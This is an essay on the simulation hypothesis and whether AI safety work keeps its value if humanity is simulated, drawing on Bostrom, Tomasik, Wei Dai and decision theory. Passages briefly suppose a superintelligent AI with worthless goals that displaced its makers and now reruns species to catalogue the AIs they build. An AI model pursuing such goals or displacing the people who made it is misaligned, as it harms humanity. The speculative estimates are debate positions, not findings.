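# If We Are Simulated, Do Our AI Safety Choices Still Count? The Correlation Between Simulated and Original Humanity

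## Ancestor simulations and the worry that simulated effort is wasted

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of a civilization's past, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious and believe their world is real. Nobody can run one today. If some later civilization ran a great many, then most of the people who ever have lives like ours might live in simulations, and only a few in base reality, the level of reality that isn't simulated. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a simulation. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about how probable it is and whether anyone should act differently because of it.

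The practical question is especially pressing for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. People who do this work often justify it by the very long future that a catastrophe would cut off. If our world is a simulation that somebody will switch off in a few decades, there is no such future, and the effort looks wasted. One reply is that our choices still count because they tend to match those of the original civilization, the unsimulated one whose history a simulation reproduces or resembles.

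### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument in 2003. Its conclusion is weaker than many people suppose. Bostrom argued only that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they become technologically mature, meaning able to run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run ancestor simulations in significant numbers.
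3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of civilizations at our stage that reach maturity, *q* the share of mature civilizations that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number of simulations that each of those runs. Assume that a simulation holds about as many people with experiences like ours as an original history does. Then for every original history there are *p* × *q* × *N* simulated ones, and the fraction of simulated people among all people with experiences like ours is

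*f* = *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1).

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred reaches maturity, that one in ten of those takes an interest in its past, and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations. Then *pqN* is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and *f* is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With the same *p* and *q*, the odds would be even if *N* were only a thousand. Bostrom expected *N* to be enormous if any civilization ran simulations at all. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, quotes his estimate that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. So *f* is close to one unless *p* is tiny (claim 1) or *q* is tiny (claim 2).

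Much of the later dispute is about the step from "most people like us live in simulations" to "we probably do." This step concerns self-locating uncertainty, which is not knowing which of several indistinguishable instances one is. An instance is one run of a person's decision procedure, whether in a brain or in a simulation. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) defines self-locating beliefs as beliefs about our location within a given possible world, as opposed to beliefs about what that world is like. Someone could know exactly how many original and simulated people there are and still not know which kind they are. Bostrom's rule is to spread one's confidence evenly over the candidates one cannot tell apart. If there are a thousand simulated people for every original one, the rule gives odds of a thousand to one in favor of being simulated.

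Bostrom has never endorsed claim 3 outright. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports Bostrom's probability for the simulation hypothesis as about 20%, while Thomas puts it nearer a third.

### Doubts, and a newer argument

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, rejects the even-spreading rule. Many hypotheses fit everything we have observed but deserve no attention, such as the hypothesis that the world will turn into plum jam tomorrow. Schwarz argues that the simulation hypothesis is one of these. It adds a hidden layer of reality behind the one we can examine, and it should start with a very low probability however many simulated people there may be. The usual argument for the simulation hypothesis is also somewhat self-defeating. Its premise that simulated people could be numerous comes from physics, neuroscience and computer engineering. But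 if we live in a simulation, we learned all of that inside it and have little reason to trust it as a guide to the computers outside. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), a paper on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, ends with a related doubt. It argues that the structure of the physical world does not fix how confident one should be of occupying one place in it rather than another, and that any rule that would fix this is a bare postulate.

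These objections are stronger against near-certainty that we are simulated than against a modest probability of it. Schwarz says he is only moderately confident that he is not living in a simulation. He also accepts that believing in one may be coherent if David Chalmers is right that trees and tables in a simulation are real trees and tables.

Another objection is that a mature civilization could simulate much besides its ancestors, such as invented worlds with no deep history, worlds whose makers reveal themselves like gods, or minds in permanent bliss. Most such worlds would be recognizable as simulations. Ours has a coherent past reaching back to the Big Bang, as an unsimulated world would. According to the objection, Bostrom therefore needs the hidden premise that most simulations of conscious beings are *ancestor* simulations, because otherwise a simulated person should expect to be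 in a much odder world than ours.

Put that way, the demand is too strong. Suppose there are one original history, ten ancestor simulations and a thousand fantasy worlds, all with equal populations. A person who sees an ordinary world can rule out the thousand, and the odds of being simulated are still ten to one. The fantasy worlds matter to someone who is unsure whether any simulations exist. If that person reasons as a random draw from all conscious beings, they would be certain to see an ordinary world if there were no simulations, but would have only an 11 in 1,011 chance (about 1%) if all these simulations existed. Seeing an ordinary world is therefore evidence against the scenario with all these simulations. The objection also supports claim 2, since computers used to simulate bliss are not simulating the twenty-first century, and it is hard to say why a superintelligent AI would want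 to simulate it. The philosopher Preston Greene gives a different reason a civilization might not create simulations, which is that doing so may raise the risk that its own simulators, if it has any, will shut it down. Greene counts this as a reason to believe that our world is unsimulated.

Thomas, on the other side, has rebuilt the argument so that it no longer depends on knowing the true ratio of simulated to original people, which nobody inside a simulation could measure. He asks what ratio we should expect if we assume we are not simulated. Our science would then describe base reality, so we could use it to estimate the ratio. The argument only needs the average ratio across the possibilities to be high, even if the ratio probably isn't.

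His worked example shows how this can persuade a skeptic that they are probably simulated. The skeptic thinks that, if they are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like them, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every original one. The expected ratio of simulated to original people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Given those chances, being an original in a world without simulations is nine times as likely as being an original in a world with them. By the even-spreading rule, being simulated is 100 times as likely as being an original in a world with simulations. The weights are 9, 1 and 100, so the odds of being simulated are 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%.

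The result holds only if the person's remaining evidence is roughly neutral between the two cases, and Thomas concedes that it may not be. We ordinarily say we know that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably fake most of that time and space to save computing power, so really knowing these things would be evidence that we are originals. Thomas tentatively answers that we may know only how the universe appears. He also keeps the even-spreading rule, so the new argument will not persuade readers who side with Schwarz about that rule either. But it does answer the complaint that the conclusion destroys its own evidence, and this seems enough to make the simulation hypothesis more than a curiosity.

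### Why many simulations would be short

How much the simulation hypothesis should change the way we live depends on how long simulations last. *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) observed that present-day simulations save money by including detail only where it matters, and that those built for human participants are limited in space and time. Hanson imagined a one-night simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, with little simulated beyond the building. If every simulation instead reproduced all of history, including the indefinite future, he thought the hypothesis would have almost no bearing on how to live, except for people who wanted to influence "real" history.

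Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) makes the fullest case for expecting simulations to be short. The main reason is the computing power that long ones need. A civilization that spreads through space will build vast computers, and simulating a planet-sized computer probably takes a computer at least that large. With the computing power for one long run, a simulator can do a great many runs that stop before the civilization reaches that stage. Errors also build up, so a simulation meant to resemble some actual history resembles it less the longer it runs.

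Another problem is that simulations within simulations could exhaust the available computing capacity. Tomasik quotes a calculation, based on an estimate by Seth Lloyd of MIT, that the universe could hold 10⁹² bits if used entirely as a quantum computer. If each simulation ran a million of its own, the sixteenth generation would number 10⁹⁶, ten thousand times the number of bits. Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, concluded that simulators would stop each run at about the time its inhabitants could simulate others. He put that time at 2050 and called long-range planning beyond it futile. The date is a guess, and the reasoning assumes that simulators cannot forbid or fake the nested runs.

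Curiosity may also lead simulators to focus on periods like ours. Tomasik expects the period just before a civilization colonizes space to attract particular interest, because so much of what comes later depends on it. For us, that period would include the arrival of advanced AI. *Our Reality*, a speculative forum essay, describes a simulator that is itself an AI with worthless goals and reruns species like ours to collect a statistical sample of the superintelligent AIs they create. Such a simulator would have little reason to simulate the millions of years afterward.

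None of this excludes long simulations. Tomasik considers a base reality with unlimited computing power, whose scientists run whole universes from beginning to end and observe any part they like. He thinks short runs would probably still outnumber long ones, just as short-lived processes outnumber long-lived ones on ordinary computers. He also argues that a civilization cannot give its simulated people more total future than its own computers can support, and that it will want some of that capacity for other things. On this reasoning, most of the long-term future lies in base reality, even if a few simulations run for a very long time.

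### What the worry is

In one estimate, which Tomasik cites, Bostrom puts the number of people who might live in the future of Earth-originating intelligence at about 10⁵². With so many possible lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk seems to outweigh any good one could do for people alive now. The worry is that in a short simulation, none of those future people would exist. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill the billions of people in the simulation would still matter a great deal to them, but it would give them only the time left before the simulation ended. Short-term help keeps its full value because its benefits come within decades, before even a short simulation ends.

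Hanson's rule is that people who don't know whether they are simulated should take a weighted average over the worlds they may live in. The result depends heavily on the weights. In a made-up example, a safety project is worth 1,000 units in base reality and 1 in a short simulation, while short-term help is worth 5 in either.

| Chance of being simulated | Value of safety project | Value of short-term help |
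|---|---|---|
| 20% (Bostrom's figure, as Harris reports it) | about 800 | 5 |
| 10 in 11 (Thomas's example) | about 92 | 5 |
| 1,000 in 1,001 (the arithmetic above) | about 2 | 5 |

Tomasik argues that the chance of being simulated rises with the size of the future, so valuing the future at far more than 1,000 units does not necessarily make safety win on every row. If mature civilizations give a fixed share of their computing to ancestor simulations, a future a thousand times larger contains a thousand times as many simulated people, and the chance of being an original drops nearly a thousandfold. In the bottom row, the larger value of the future and the smaller chance of being an original roughly cancel.

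They do not cancel for someone who thinks it quite possible that there are no ancestor simulations at all. If there are none, that person is certainly an original, and a larger future counts in full. Michael Vassar makes a similar point in a remark Tomasik quotes, that a man who believes he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even though most people who believe this are in asylums, because his actions matter enormously if he is right. This seems a good answer to the worry for a person choosing on behalf of a single world, provided the chance that there are no simulations is more than negligible. Tomasik resists it by counting all of a person's instances together, which also changes the calculation for short-term help.

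Hanson advised people to care less about their own future and humanity's, and to live more for today. He used "should" to mean only whatever satisfies ordinary human preferences, and he qualified his advice with "all else equal" throughout. Some of his other recommendations favor safety work. He expected simulators to prefer worlds that resemble their own recorded past. Since that past produced rich and powerful descendants, people who want their world to continue should make it look likely to do the same. He also advised taking part in pivotal events, because simulators may keep the interesting parts running. All these recommendations rest on untested guesses about what simulators want. They are also based only on what a person's choice causes in each world that person may live in, and leave out anything it might reveal or settle about the choice of a counterpart in the original civilization.

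## The argument that our choices still count, step by step

The idea that a simulated person's choice might settle something in the original civilization goes back at least to 2010 and LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In a video Q&A, a reader had asked the forum's founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, how likely it is that our world is the bottom layer of reality. Yudkowsky answered with a joke, but a commenter argued seriously that we may well be simulated, because AI will very probably arrive by 2070 and the beings who come after it will run simulations of people like us.

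Wei Dai replied that people should not assign probabilities to which copy they are. He had recently proposed updateless decision theory, the rule of following the policy that looks best from a prior standpoint, before learning where one is. He said people should regard themselves as all their copies at once, including the ones in ancestor simulations and the one in 2010, and choose for all of them. Their choice then depends on their preferences, and someone who thinks the original's decisions have by far the most important consequences will "act mostly as if that was the only copy." Yudkowsky agreed.

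The three-sentence comment assumes that the copies decide alike. In the talk *Why Now?*, Jaan Tallinn (2012), who helped create Skype and funds AI safety research, illustrated the idea with a story. Fred, a programmer, volunteers for a sleep study. While he sleeps, the scientists use a matter replicator to copy him and his room. He spends the next day in both rooms, and the following night they merge the two again. Fred notices nothing. Tallinn thought it absurd for Fred to ask during that day whether he was in the left room or the right one, since he was in both. If the universe is large enough, we are in Fred's position, with some copies in simulations and others in physical worlds. Tallinn said it would be crazy to abandon the copies in physical worlds by acting as if we were in a simulation about to end, because in a deterministic world they can only mirror what we do.

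Determinism alone doesn't guarantee that, because two identical machines are only certain to behave alike if they start in the same state and receive the same inputs. Fred's rooms met that condition because the scientists built them to, but a simulation of a whole civilization may not meet it.

Brian Tomasik put the claim most plainly, in a LessWrong comment that seems to date from 2014, since its calculation uses that year's population as a unit. His essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk links to the comment as a simpler version of the essay's argument. If all our copies choose alike, he wrote, then even simulated people who work for the far future "can timelessly affect what happens in the basement," meaning base reality. "Timelessly" refers to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it fixed the output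 of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Tomasik then calculated that matching choices also multiply the value of short-term help.

### The five steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. There is, or was, an original civilization that faces the choice about AI safety that we face.
2. Its choice matches ours.
3. Its choice affects a very large future.
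4. A rational agent should count the outcomes of matching choices along with the effects of its own.
5. Therefore work on AI safety keeps much of its value even if we are simulated.

The argument requires an original civilization, so it doesn't apply to invented worlds. If our simulators made up a planet of primates, nobody outside the simulation ever faced our choice. Tomasik allows for such cases, in which the simulators may have added miracles or given us laws of physics that hold nowhere else. He notes that short-term help becomes more important in such a world, because we would have many simulated copies but hardly any who could affect a far future. An unsimulated civilization that resembles ours but never came close to building advanced AI would not support the argument either.

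The matching premise requires that the original humanity be more likely to choose caution if we choose it than if we don't, because both choices come from the same or similar reasoning. This is logical correlation, in which two choices match although neither causes the other. The premise rules out simulated people who reason in their own way and simulators who interfere with the decision, for instance by making some populations more reckless than the original to compare the results. It doesn't require the two worlds to be physically identical. Tomasik counts any physical structure as a copy of a person if its decision-making mirrors that person's at a high level. The copy needs the same sensory inputs and behavior for a period that may be short, and its wider surroundings can differ.

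The argument also requires that the original's future be large and that it depend on what the original does about AI. Pablo Stafforini (2013), in *The simulation argument and human extinction*, a post on a utilitarian forum, pointed out how this could fail. If Bostrom's first claim is true and almost all civilizations at our stage die out early, the case for concentrating on extinction risk loses much of its force, since we will soon perish whatever we do. Even if our choices perfectly matched those of a doomed original, they would save nobody. The premise also fails if the original would have survived any decision about AI.

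Most of the philosophical dispute is about step 4. A simulated person's choice doesn't cause the original's. No signal passes between them, and if the simulators are descendants simulating their own past, the original chose long before the simulation began. Under causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, a simulated person should therefore ignore the original's future. Anyone who accepts step 4 has to reject that theory, at least for choices like this one. Under evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on having chosen it, the original's future can count.

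Tomasik made the same distinction in Stafforini's thread. Another participant had suggested discouraging ancestor simulations to make civilizations less likely to run them. Tomasik thought this would make no sense to a causal decision theorist but would make sense to an evidential or timeless one. Discouraging simulations now can't stop anyone from having already simulated us, but it may be evidence of what other civilizations decide.

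A variation on Fred's sleep study shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose the scientists make a thousand replicas of Fred and his room, and each room has a heavy lever. The lever in the original room sends out medicine that will save 100 people, and the others do nothing. Fred knows all this but can't tell which room he is in. If he counts only what his own pull causes, it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of saving the 100 people, or about 0.1 lives on average. But all the Freds are exactly alike and will do the same thing, so the 100 people will live if he pulls and die if he doesn't. Anyone who thinks Fred should value his pull at 100 lives rather than 0.1 already accepts something like step 4. A causal decision theorist will answer that Fred shouldn't count the other pulls, because his own doesn't cause them.

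The conclusion is only that safety work keeps *much* of its value, because the match may be loose and the premises are uncertain. It also doesn't follow that safety work is the best thing a simulated person can do, since short-term help has matching instances too.

### Acting like Napoleon

This argument differs from Vassar's remark about the man who believes he is Napoleon, which is an argument from the stakes. The remark amounts to advice to act as if we were originals because only originals matter much. Aron Vallinder gave a numerical version in reply to Stafforini. If each of Bostrom's three claims has a probability of one third, and reducing extinction risk has its full value only if the second is true, then the expected value of the work is a third of what we first thought. Vallinder judged that this makes little difference when the future at stake is so large.

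The stakes argument requires only a fair chance of being the real one and very large consequences if so. It doesn't depend on correlation, so a causal decision theorist can accept it, and it would hold even if no simulated choice matched an original one. In the asylum example, the patients don't reason like Napoleon, and we can't infer what he did at Austerlitz from what they decide.

Its weakness is that the value shrinks along with the chance of being an original. For Fred among his thousand replicas, it gives the same 0.1 lives as the causal calculation. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, imagined that the experience of looking around a room might occur in 10²⁰ ancestor simulations for every time it occurs in base reality. That would dilute a person's probable leverage over the future, though he added that it may still be large. If 10⁵² future people are at stake, dividing by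 10²⁰ leaves 10³², still far more than anyone could help in the short term. But that advantage disappears if Tomasik is right that bigger futures contain proportionally more simulations. For people who think of themselves as all their copies, however, Tomasik finds that the simulation hypothesis *increases* their leverage, and that it increases the leverage of short-term actions most.

If we learned for certain that we are simulated, the stakes argument would no longer apply. The correlation argument could still hold, since the original civilization's choice might still be correlated with ours. It would probably be weaker, though, because we would be reasoning from information that nobody in the original civilization had. The correlation argument is strongest for people who don't know whether they are simulated, provided that the people of the original civilization didn't know either.

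Tallinn conflated the two points. He quoted Vassar's line and then turned directly to the physical copies that mirror us, as if the second point merely explained the first. Wei Dai's comment could cause the same confusion, because the stakes argument also supports acting as if the original were the only copy.

### Sending ideas to the simulators

A simulated civilization might also affect the outside world through ordinary causation, if somebody is watching. Tallinn gave this as his first reason for behaving as if our world were physical. He argued that nobody would run a simulation without caring about the results, so we influence the simulators' world by controlling those results.

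Vallinder described a case in which safety research would be exactly what the simulators wanted to study. In this case, a civilization can emulate human brains on computers but has no all-powerful superintelligence, and it fears destroying itself. It could run many ancestor simulations at high speed, find out what the surviving civilizations have in common, and adopt the same strategies. Our work on extinction risk could then help save the people simulating us. Peter Hurford, another participant in Stafforini's thread, was amused by the thought that every simulated civilization might think of the same plan and start its own simulations to find the answer.

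Nothing here depends on a match with an original civilization. The influence runs from our world to the simulators through whatever they observe, so a causal decision theorist has no quarrel with it in principle. Tomasik nevertheless finds the argument weak, for four reasons:

- Simulators who wanted to learn about the universe in general would do better to use artificial general intelligence than to build fake worlds full of primates, only a fraction of whom do any research.
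- If they just want to see how civilizations develop, we show them that whatever we do, and the hope gives us no reason to do one thing and not another.
- If ours is one of a huge number of simulations, what they learn from it in particular is small, like a single reply in a survey of 5,000 people.
- We may not want to help them, since their values could be opposed to ours.

The first two of these don't apply to Vallinder's case, because its simulators have no superintelligence to ask and want to know which precautions work. The case is narrow, though, and Vallinder saw two problems with it. A civilization that could also simulate the physical universe accurately might already be able to deal with its own extinction risks, and the simulators might shut down all the simulations once they had their answer.

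The comparison with a survey seems less damaging than Tomasik suggests. One reply hardly changes a survey's result, but if thousands of simulated populations reason alike, their replies change together, and anyone who accepts step 4 may count them all. However, this defense relies on the same logic as the correlation argument, and it doesn't address the simulators' values. Wei Dai now gives influence through simulations more weight than in 2010. Still, using the hope of such influence as a reason to do AI safety work in particular requires a lot of guesswork about what the simulators want to know.

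### Is it Pascal's wager again?

A commenter in the 2010 thread objected to Wei Dai's advice. The commenter had seen this kind of reasoning before (that we should act as if our choices matter, because we lose nothing if they don't) and had always distrusted it because it looked too much like Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it is prudent to believe in God, since the believer gains everything if God exists and loses very little if not.

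When Wei Dai asked for an explanation, the commenter described the wager's general form. If believing a claim brings a reward when the claim is true, and neither reward nor penalty when it is false, then it is best to believe it whatever the evidence. Here the claim is "I am not simulated." By the commenter's reasoning, a person should believe this because the belief motivates them to work, and the work does good if they are not simulated. If they are simulated, they are of no use to the real world anyway.

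This objection fails against the five steps. Pascal recommends a belief for its benefits, and the usual complaint is that benefits are not evidence that a belief is true. The correlation argument recommends an act, so that complaint doesn't apply. Someone who thinks there is a 99.9% chance that we are simulated can find the argument convincing and take up safety work because of it without changing that estimate.

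The commenter's pattern also holds only if a simulated person is of no use to the real world, and the four premises imply the opposite. If the original's choice matches ours, and if we should count its results, then safety work is worthwhile whether or not we are simulated, so we don't have to bet on which is true.

The stakes argument is closer to Pascal's wager. It is also a case for acting rather than believing, so it isn't wishful thinking, but nearly all the benefit comes from one of the two possibilities, which may be very improbable. A better comparison is what Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to save an unimaginable number of lives in return. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can always name a number big enough to make paying look worthwhile.

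Hanson replied that in a world with so many people, very few can decide what happens to all the rest. The chance of being one of those few should therefore fall as the number of people rises. Tomasik thinks simulations are a natural way for this to happen, since most of the populations that seem able to shape the far future may be simulated. He calls an exclusive focus on the far future a mild form of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky has objected to looser uses of the phrase, saying that people now apply it to any high-stakes charitable appeal, even when the chance of success isn't supposed to be low.

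The correlation argument can also involve small probabilities, because it needs all four of its premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an independent 70% chance should give all four together about 24%, which is not small. Someone who gives each premise 10% should give all four together one chance in 10,000. If that person still does safety work because 10⁵² lives may be at stake, the commenter's suspicion seems fair again, although it now concerns the premises rather than where we are.

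Wei Dai's own version goes further by not assigning a probability to being simulated, partly on the ground that the original's decision can affect whether the simulations exist at all. A later comment in the thread called this sort of answer "technically correct but incomplete" and offered a test case. A device will reveal at midnight tomorrow whether you are simulated. You can connect it to a second device, which will give you some amount of pleasure if you are and some amount of pain if you aren't. Little you can do before midnight would have far-reaching consequences. Should you switch the second device on?

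Suppose the pleasure is worth 1 unit, the pain is worth −10, and you have a thousand simulated copies. Switching it on gains 1,000 − 10 = 990 units if you add up the results for all the copies, but loses 10 if you act as if the original were the only copy. You could follow the instruction to choose for all your copies and still use either sum. You have to give each outcome some weight, and that weight plays much the same role as the probability that Wei Dai wanted to do without. But the advice to favor the original was for people who think the original's decisions have the most far-reaching consequences, and if step 3 is true, the choice about AI safety is such a decision.

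## Whether there is an original civilization that faces our choice

The first premise is that there is, or was, an unsimulated civilization with the same choice to make about AI as we have. If we live in a simulation, that depends on what our simulators are trying to simulate. *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) describes civilizations that simulate their "evolutionary history (or variations thereof)," which covers both faithful replays of real history and altered versions of it. Simulators might also model a civilization that could have existed but never did, or invent a world with no counterpart anywhere.

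### Replays and reruns

A faithful replay has an original civilization by definition, and that civilization faced our choice because the replay copies its people and their circumstances. Some of those people survived the arrival of AI if the simulators are their descendants, but perhaps none did if the simulator is an AI that displaced them.

Most simulators, though, would have little need to replay history faithfully. Bostrom noted that a realistic simulation of human experience needs only enough detail that the people in it don't notice irregularities, so it can be convincing without being accurate. Accuracy would matter more to someone who wanted to bring back the dead, because a person with the wrong memories would be somebody else. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) count such "resurrectional" simulations among the most probable kinds,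 along with simulations of a single person that need little computing power and ones that show the origin of the first artificial general intelligence. They think all the probable kinds except the resurrectional ones risk termination within hundreds of years or less. So safety work may also have a longer future inside the simulations that are most certain to have an original.

A rerun starts from some point in real history and lets events unfold differently. Whether its original faced our choice depends on when the two diverge. A rerun that branches off in 2020 has an original with the same people and AI companies. One that starts from the Big Bang may produce humans who have no counterparts in the simulators' history. A comment on *Our Reality*, the 2025 LessWrong post by Miller and Turchin about an AI that simulates species like ours, describes both kinds. Simulators might make 10¹⁰⁰ runs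 from the Big Bang and collect statistics, or they might save effort by starting most of their runs at moments when a small disturbance changes a great deal.

The second method would often give us an original that was just like us until recently. But it also favors worlds in which important events could easily have gone the other way, and the commenter would expect people in those worlds to see many coincidences with roughly even odds. If the choice about AI depends on such a coincidence, the original may have chosen differently even if its people were very similar to us.

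### Civilizations that might have existed

Turchin and colleagues think that aliens are more likely than our own descendants to be simulating us. Humanity might die out early, or its descendants might refuse on ethical grounds to simulate anyone, but neither would stop aliens from simulating people like us. They therefore replace Bostrom's three claims with two: either we live in a simulation, or things that create simulations are absent or extremely rare in the universe. They suggest that a civilization trying to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why it sees no aliens, could simulate many possible civilizations to estimate how common each kind is. They call this a Fermi simulation.

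Some simulations run by aliens would have an original civilization. For example, aliens might reach Earth long after humans went extinct, find human DNA and recreate us. The original humanity faced our choice but died out, so the correlation argument would work only if a different choice could have saved it. In another scenario, Earth never existed, and a nonhuman intelligence is trying out different starting conditions for evolution.

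A second comment on *Our Reality* responds to someone who had argued that base reality is what we should care about. The commenter wrote that alien simulators would be modeling possible or even hypothetical worlds, so "there are no copies of me in base ..." For people in such a simulation, the commenter thought, all that matters is what its owners conclude from it, and it is unclear what we should want them to conclude. If this is right, the correlation argument fails at its first step, and we can only hope to influence the simulators.

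But the comment overlooks why anyone would run such a simulation. The AI in the post wants to know which rivals it may meet in space, and it can't learn that from a survey of possible civilizations unless real ones resemble them. Miller and Turchin's *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (2025), an open letter to the supposed simulator, relies on the same idea. (A paperclip maximizer is a stock example of an AI with a worthless goal.) They reason that if civilizations like ours routinely build AIs, the simulator could learn a lot by cataloguing the ones that simulated species build. In *Our Reality* they concede that an AI that expected never to meet another superintelligence might not need the survey. So if they are right about why we exist, our simulator probably has good reason to think that other civilizations build advanced AI. Those civilizations need not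 be doubles of ours, but many may face much the same choice.

A commenter in the thread pointed out that people in unsimulated civilizations have grounds similar to ours for suspecting that they are simulated, and that this suspicion could affect the AI they build. A simulator who wanted accurate results would have to let its subjects have the same suspicion. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, added that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as base reality, and said he would follow about the same policy whether or not he was in a simulation.

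This defense is weaker if the simulator runs careless species more often than wise ones, as Miller and Turchin suppose. They reason that AIs that serve their makers are less varied, so a few runs are enough to survey them. The typical real civilization would then be more careful than the typical simulated one. The defense is also weaker for a Fermi simulation, whose makers may be running it because they don't know whether anyone else exists, and perhaps nobody does.

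An invented world has no original. Turchin and colleagues compare it to our computer games full of magical dragons, which don't exist in our own world. People in an invented world could not easily tell that it was invented, since anyone who grew up with dragons would find them ordinary.

### The books on the shelf

Even a civilization that simulates its own past will get most of the details wrong. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) imagines an office worker who hears the government announce on television that it will one day run a billion ancestor simulations. Much of history will be lost by then, and none of the simulated people will have the same books on their shelves as the worker. This is close to the ordinary picture of our world, in which we are unsimulated, our descendants may simulate the twenty-first century, and no simulated person ever sees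 exactly what we see.

Carlsmith argues that the worker can't infer from the shelf of books that they aren't simulated. He compares the situation to waking up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. You read on a sign that there are ten people in such rooms, nine of them simulated, and that each has a different number drawn at random. Nobody else has a 3, but a simulated person was as likely to get it as the unsimulated one, so your chance of being simulated is still 90%. The books are like the 3, because simulated governments may be making the same announcement to a billion simulated workers, each with a shelf of books that nobody else has.

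The bookshelf therefore weakens the simulation argument only a little, but it weakens the correlation argument more. If the worker is simulated, the corresponding person in the original civilization owned different books or never existed. Exact duplicates like Fred and his replicas would be rare. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom and Chalmers both concede that even a detailed ancestor simulation would presumably not reproduce anyone's experience exactly. In Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay, a copy must share one's sensory inputs, so by that standard the worker could have no copies after glancing at the shelf.

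So the argument has to rest on similarity. People in the original civilization must resemble us in whatever leads us to choose as we do about AI, but they can differ in everything else. Another of Carlsmith's cases suggests that small differences may matter little. A scientist builds a scanner that creates simulated people whose experiences are indistinguishable from those of whoever is in a certain room. Suppose the scanner fails to capture the random speckles of light in the person's visual field. It would be strange if different speckles changed what the scientist decided to do. A difference in what people have read could matter more, since one person may have started to worry about AI only after reading a particular book. It is harder to determine how closely similar people's choices will match ours than whether such people exist.

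Carlsmith's version of the simulation argument also makes it less certain that there was an original *humanity*. Suppose the government announces that it will never simulate humans, only a billion civilizations of squid people. Humans who hear this could still be simulated, even though the announcement seems to rule that out. Lions might be simulating a billion human civilizations, each with a government that announces it will simulate squid people. Carlsmith sees no reason, before looking at the evidence, to expect humans to be the simulators rather than the simulated. People who hear the announcement should therefore take the lions' world seriously, and that world has a billion simulated humanities and no original one. The lions may have had to decide about AI too, but it's a stretch to assume they reasoned like us. Carlsmith calls this extension of the argument his best guess and admits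 that it is counterintuitive.

### When simulated people reason differently

Tomasik considers what happens if simulated people don't share a decision procedure with any biological person. In his scenario, the simulated humans (S's) all reason exactly like one another but not like the biological humans on Earth (B's). Everyone believes they are on Earth, and you can't tell by introspection which procedure you are running. Tomasik tentatively gives each procedure even odds of being yours. If you are a B, your choice determines what the B's do but not what the S's do. If you are an S, it determines what all the S's do, but none of them has a far future to protect.

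Suppose, for illustration, that there are one B and a thousand S's. Safety work is worth 1,000 units when the B does it and nothing when an S does it, while short-term help is worth 5 units whoever gives it. If you are equally likely to be the B or an S, safety work has an expected value of ½ × 1,000 = 500. Short-term help has an expected value of ½ × 5 + ½ × 1,000 × 5 = 2,502.5, where the factor of 1,000 appears because the S's all act together. The table compares this case with one in which everybody reasons alike and one in which nobody does.

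| Who reasons alike | Chance of being the B | Value of safety work | Value of short-term help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The B and all the S's | not needed, since you choose for everyone | 1,000 | 5,005 |
| Only the S's | 1 in 2 | 500 | 2,502.5 |
| Nobody | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 | 5 |

Safety work is worth about a fifth as much as short-term help in every row. Tomasik found the same thing algebraically and concluded that the comparison is fairly robust, though he had not checked every case. In the first row, safety work is valuable because a simulated person's choice matches the B's, but in the other two, all of its value comes from the chance that you are the B, as in the stakes argument.

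The middle row also depends on dividing your confidence between procedures instead of people. Bostrom's even-spreading rule would give you a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the B. If you used that figure and still chose for all the S's at once, safety work would be worth about 1 unit and short-term help nearly 5,000. Tomasik calls his even split naive and says he is still a bit confused about how to reason when you don't know which procedure you are.

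Greene's argument in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* gives some reason to doubt that B's and S's would differ so sharply. He argues that simulated people would behave as unsimulated people do only if the computation behind their behavior nearly matched that of a human mind. He uses this to show that they would be conscious, but it also implies that a simulator who wants to know what real people would choose should make the S's reason like B's.

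Commenters on *Our Reality* disagreed about how much detail a simulator would need to learn what kind of AI humans would build. One observed that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and suspected that crude models, perhaps with nobody conscious in them, would give a rough answer. Another thought that a simulator could fake most of the physical world but would have to simulate the brains in detail to get the decisions right. If the crude models contain nobody conscious, we are not in one, so the second view is the one that matters for us. Tomasik mentions that human thought might depend on quantum effects that take too much computation to reproduce, in which case simulating brains in that much detail would not be feasible.

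### A large enough universe

The commenter who denied that we have copies in base reality made an exception for an infinite multiverse. Tomasik likewise assumes in most of his essay that we have a few unsimulated copies somewhere in the multiverse. The reasoning is that if a civilization like ours can arise without simulators, it probably has somewhere. Suppose the chance that one arises on any given suitable planet is only 1 in 10³⁰, and that what happens on each planet is independent of the rest. The probability of at least one such civilization is then about 63% among 10³⁰ suitable planets, and over 99.99% among ten times as many.

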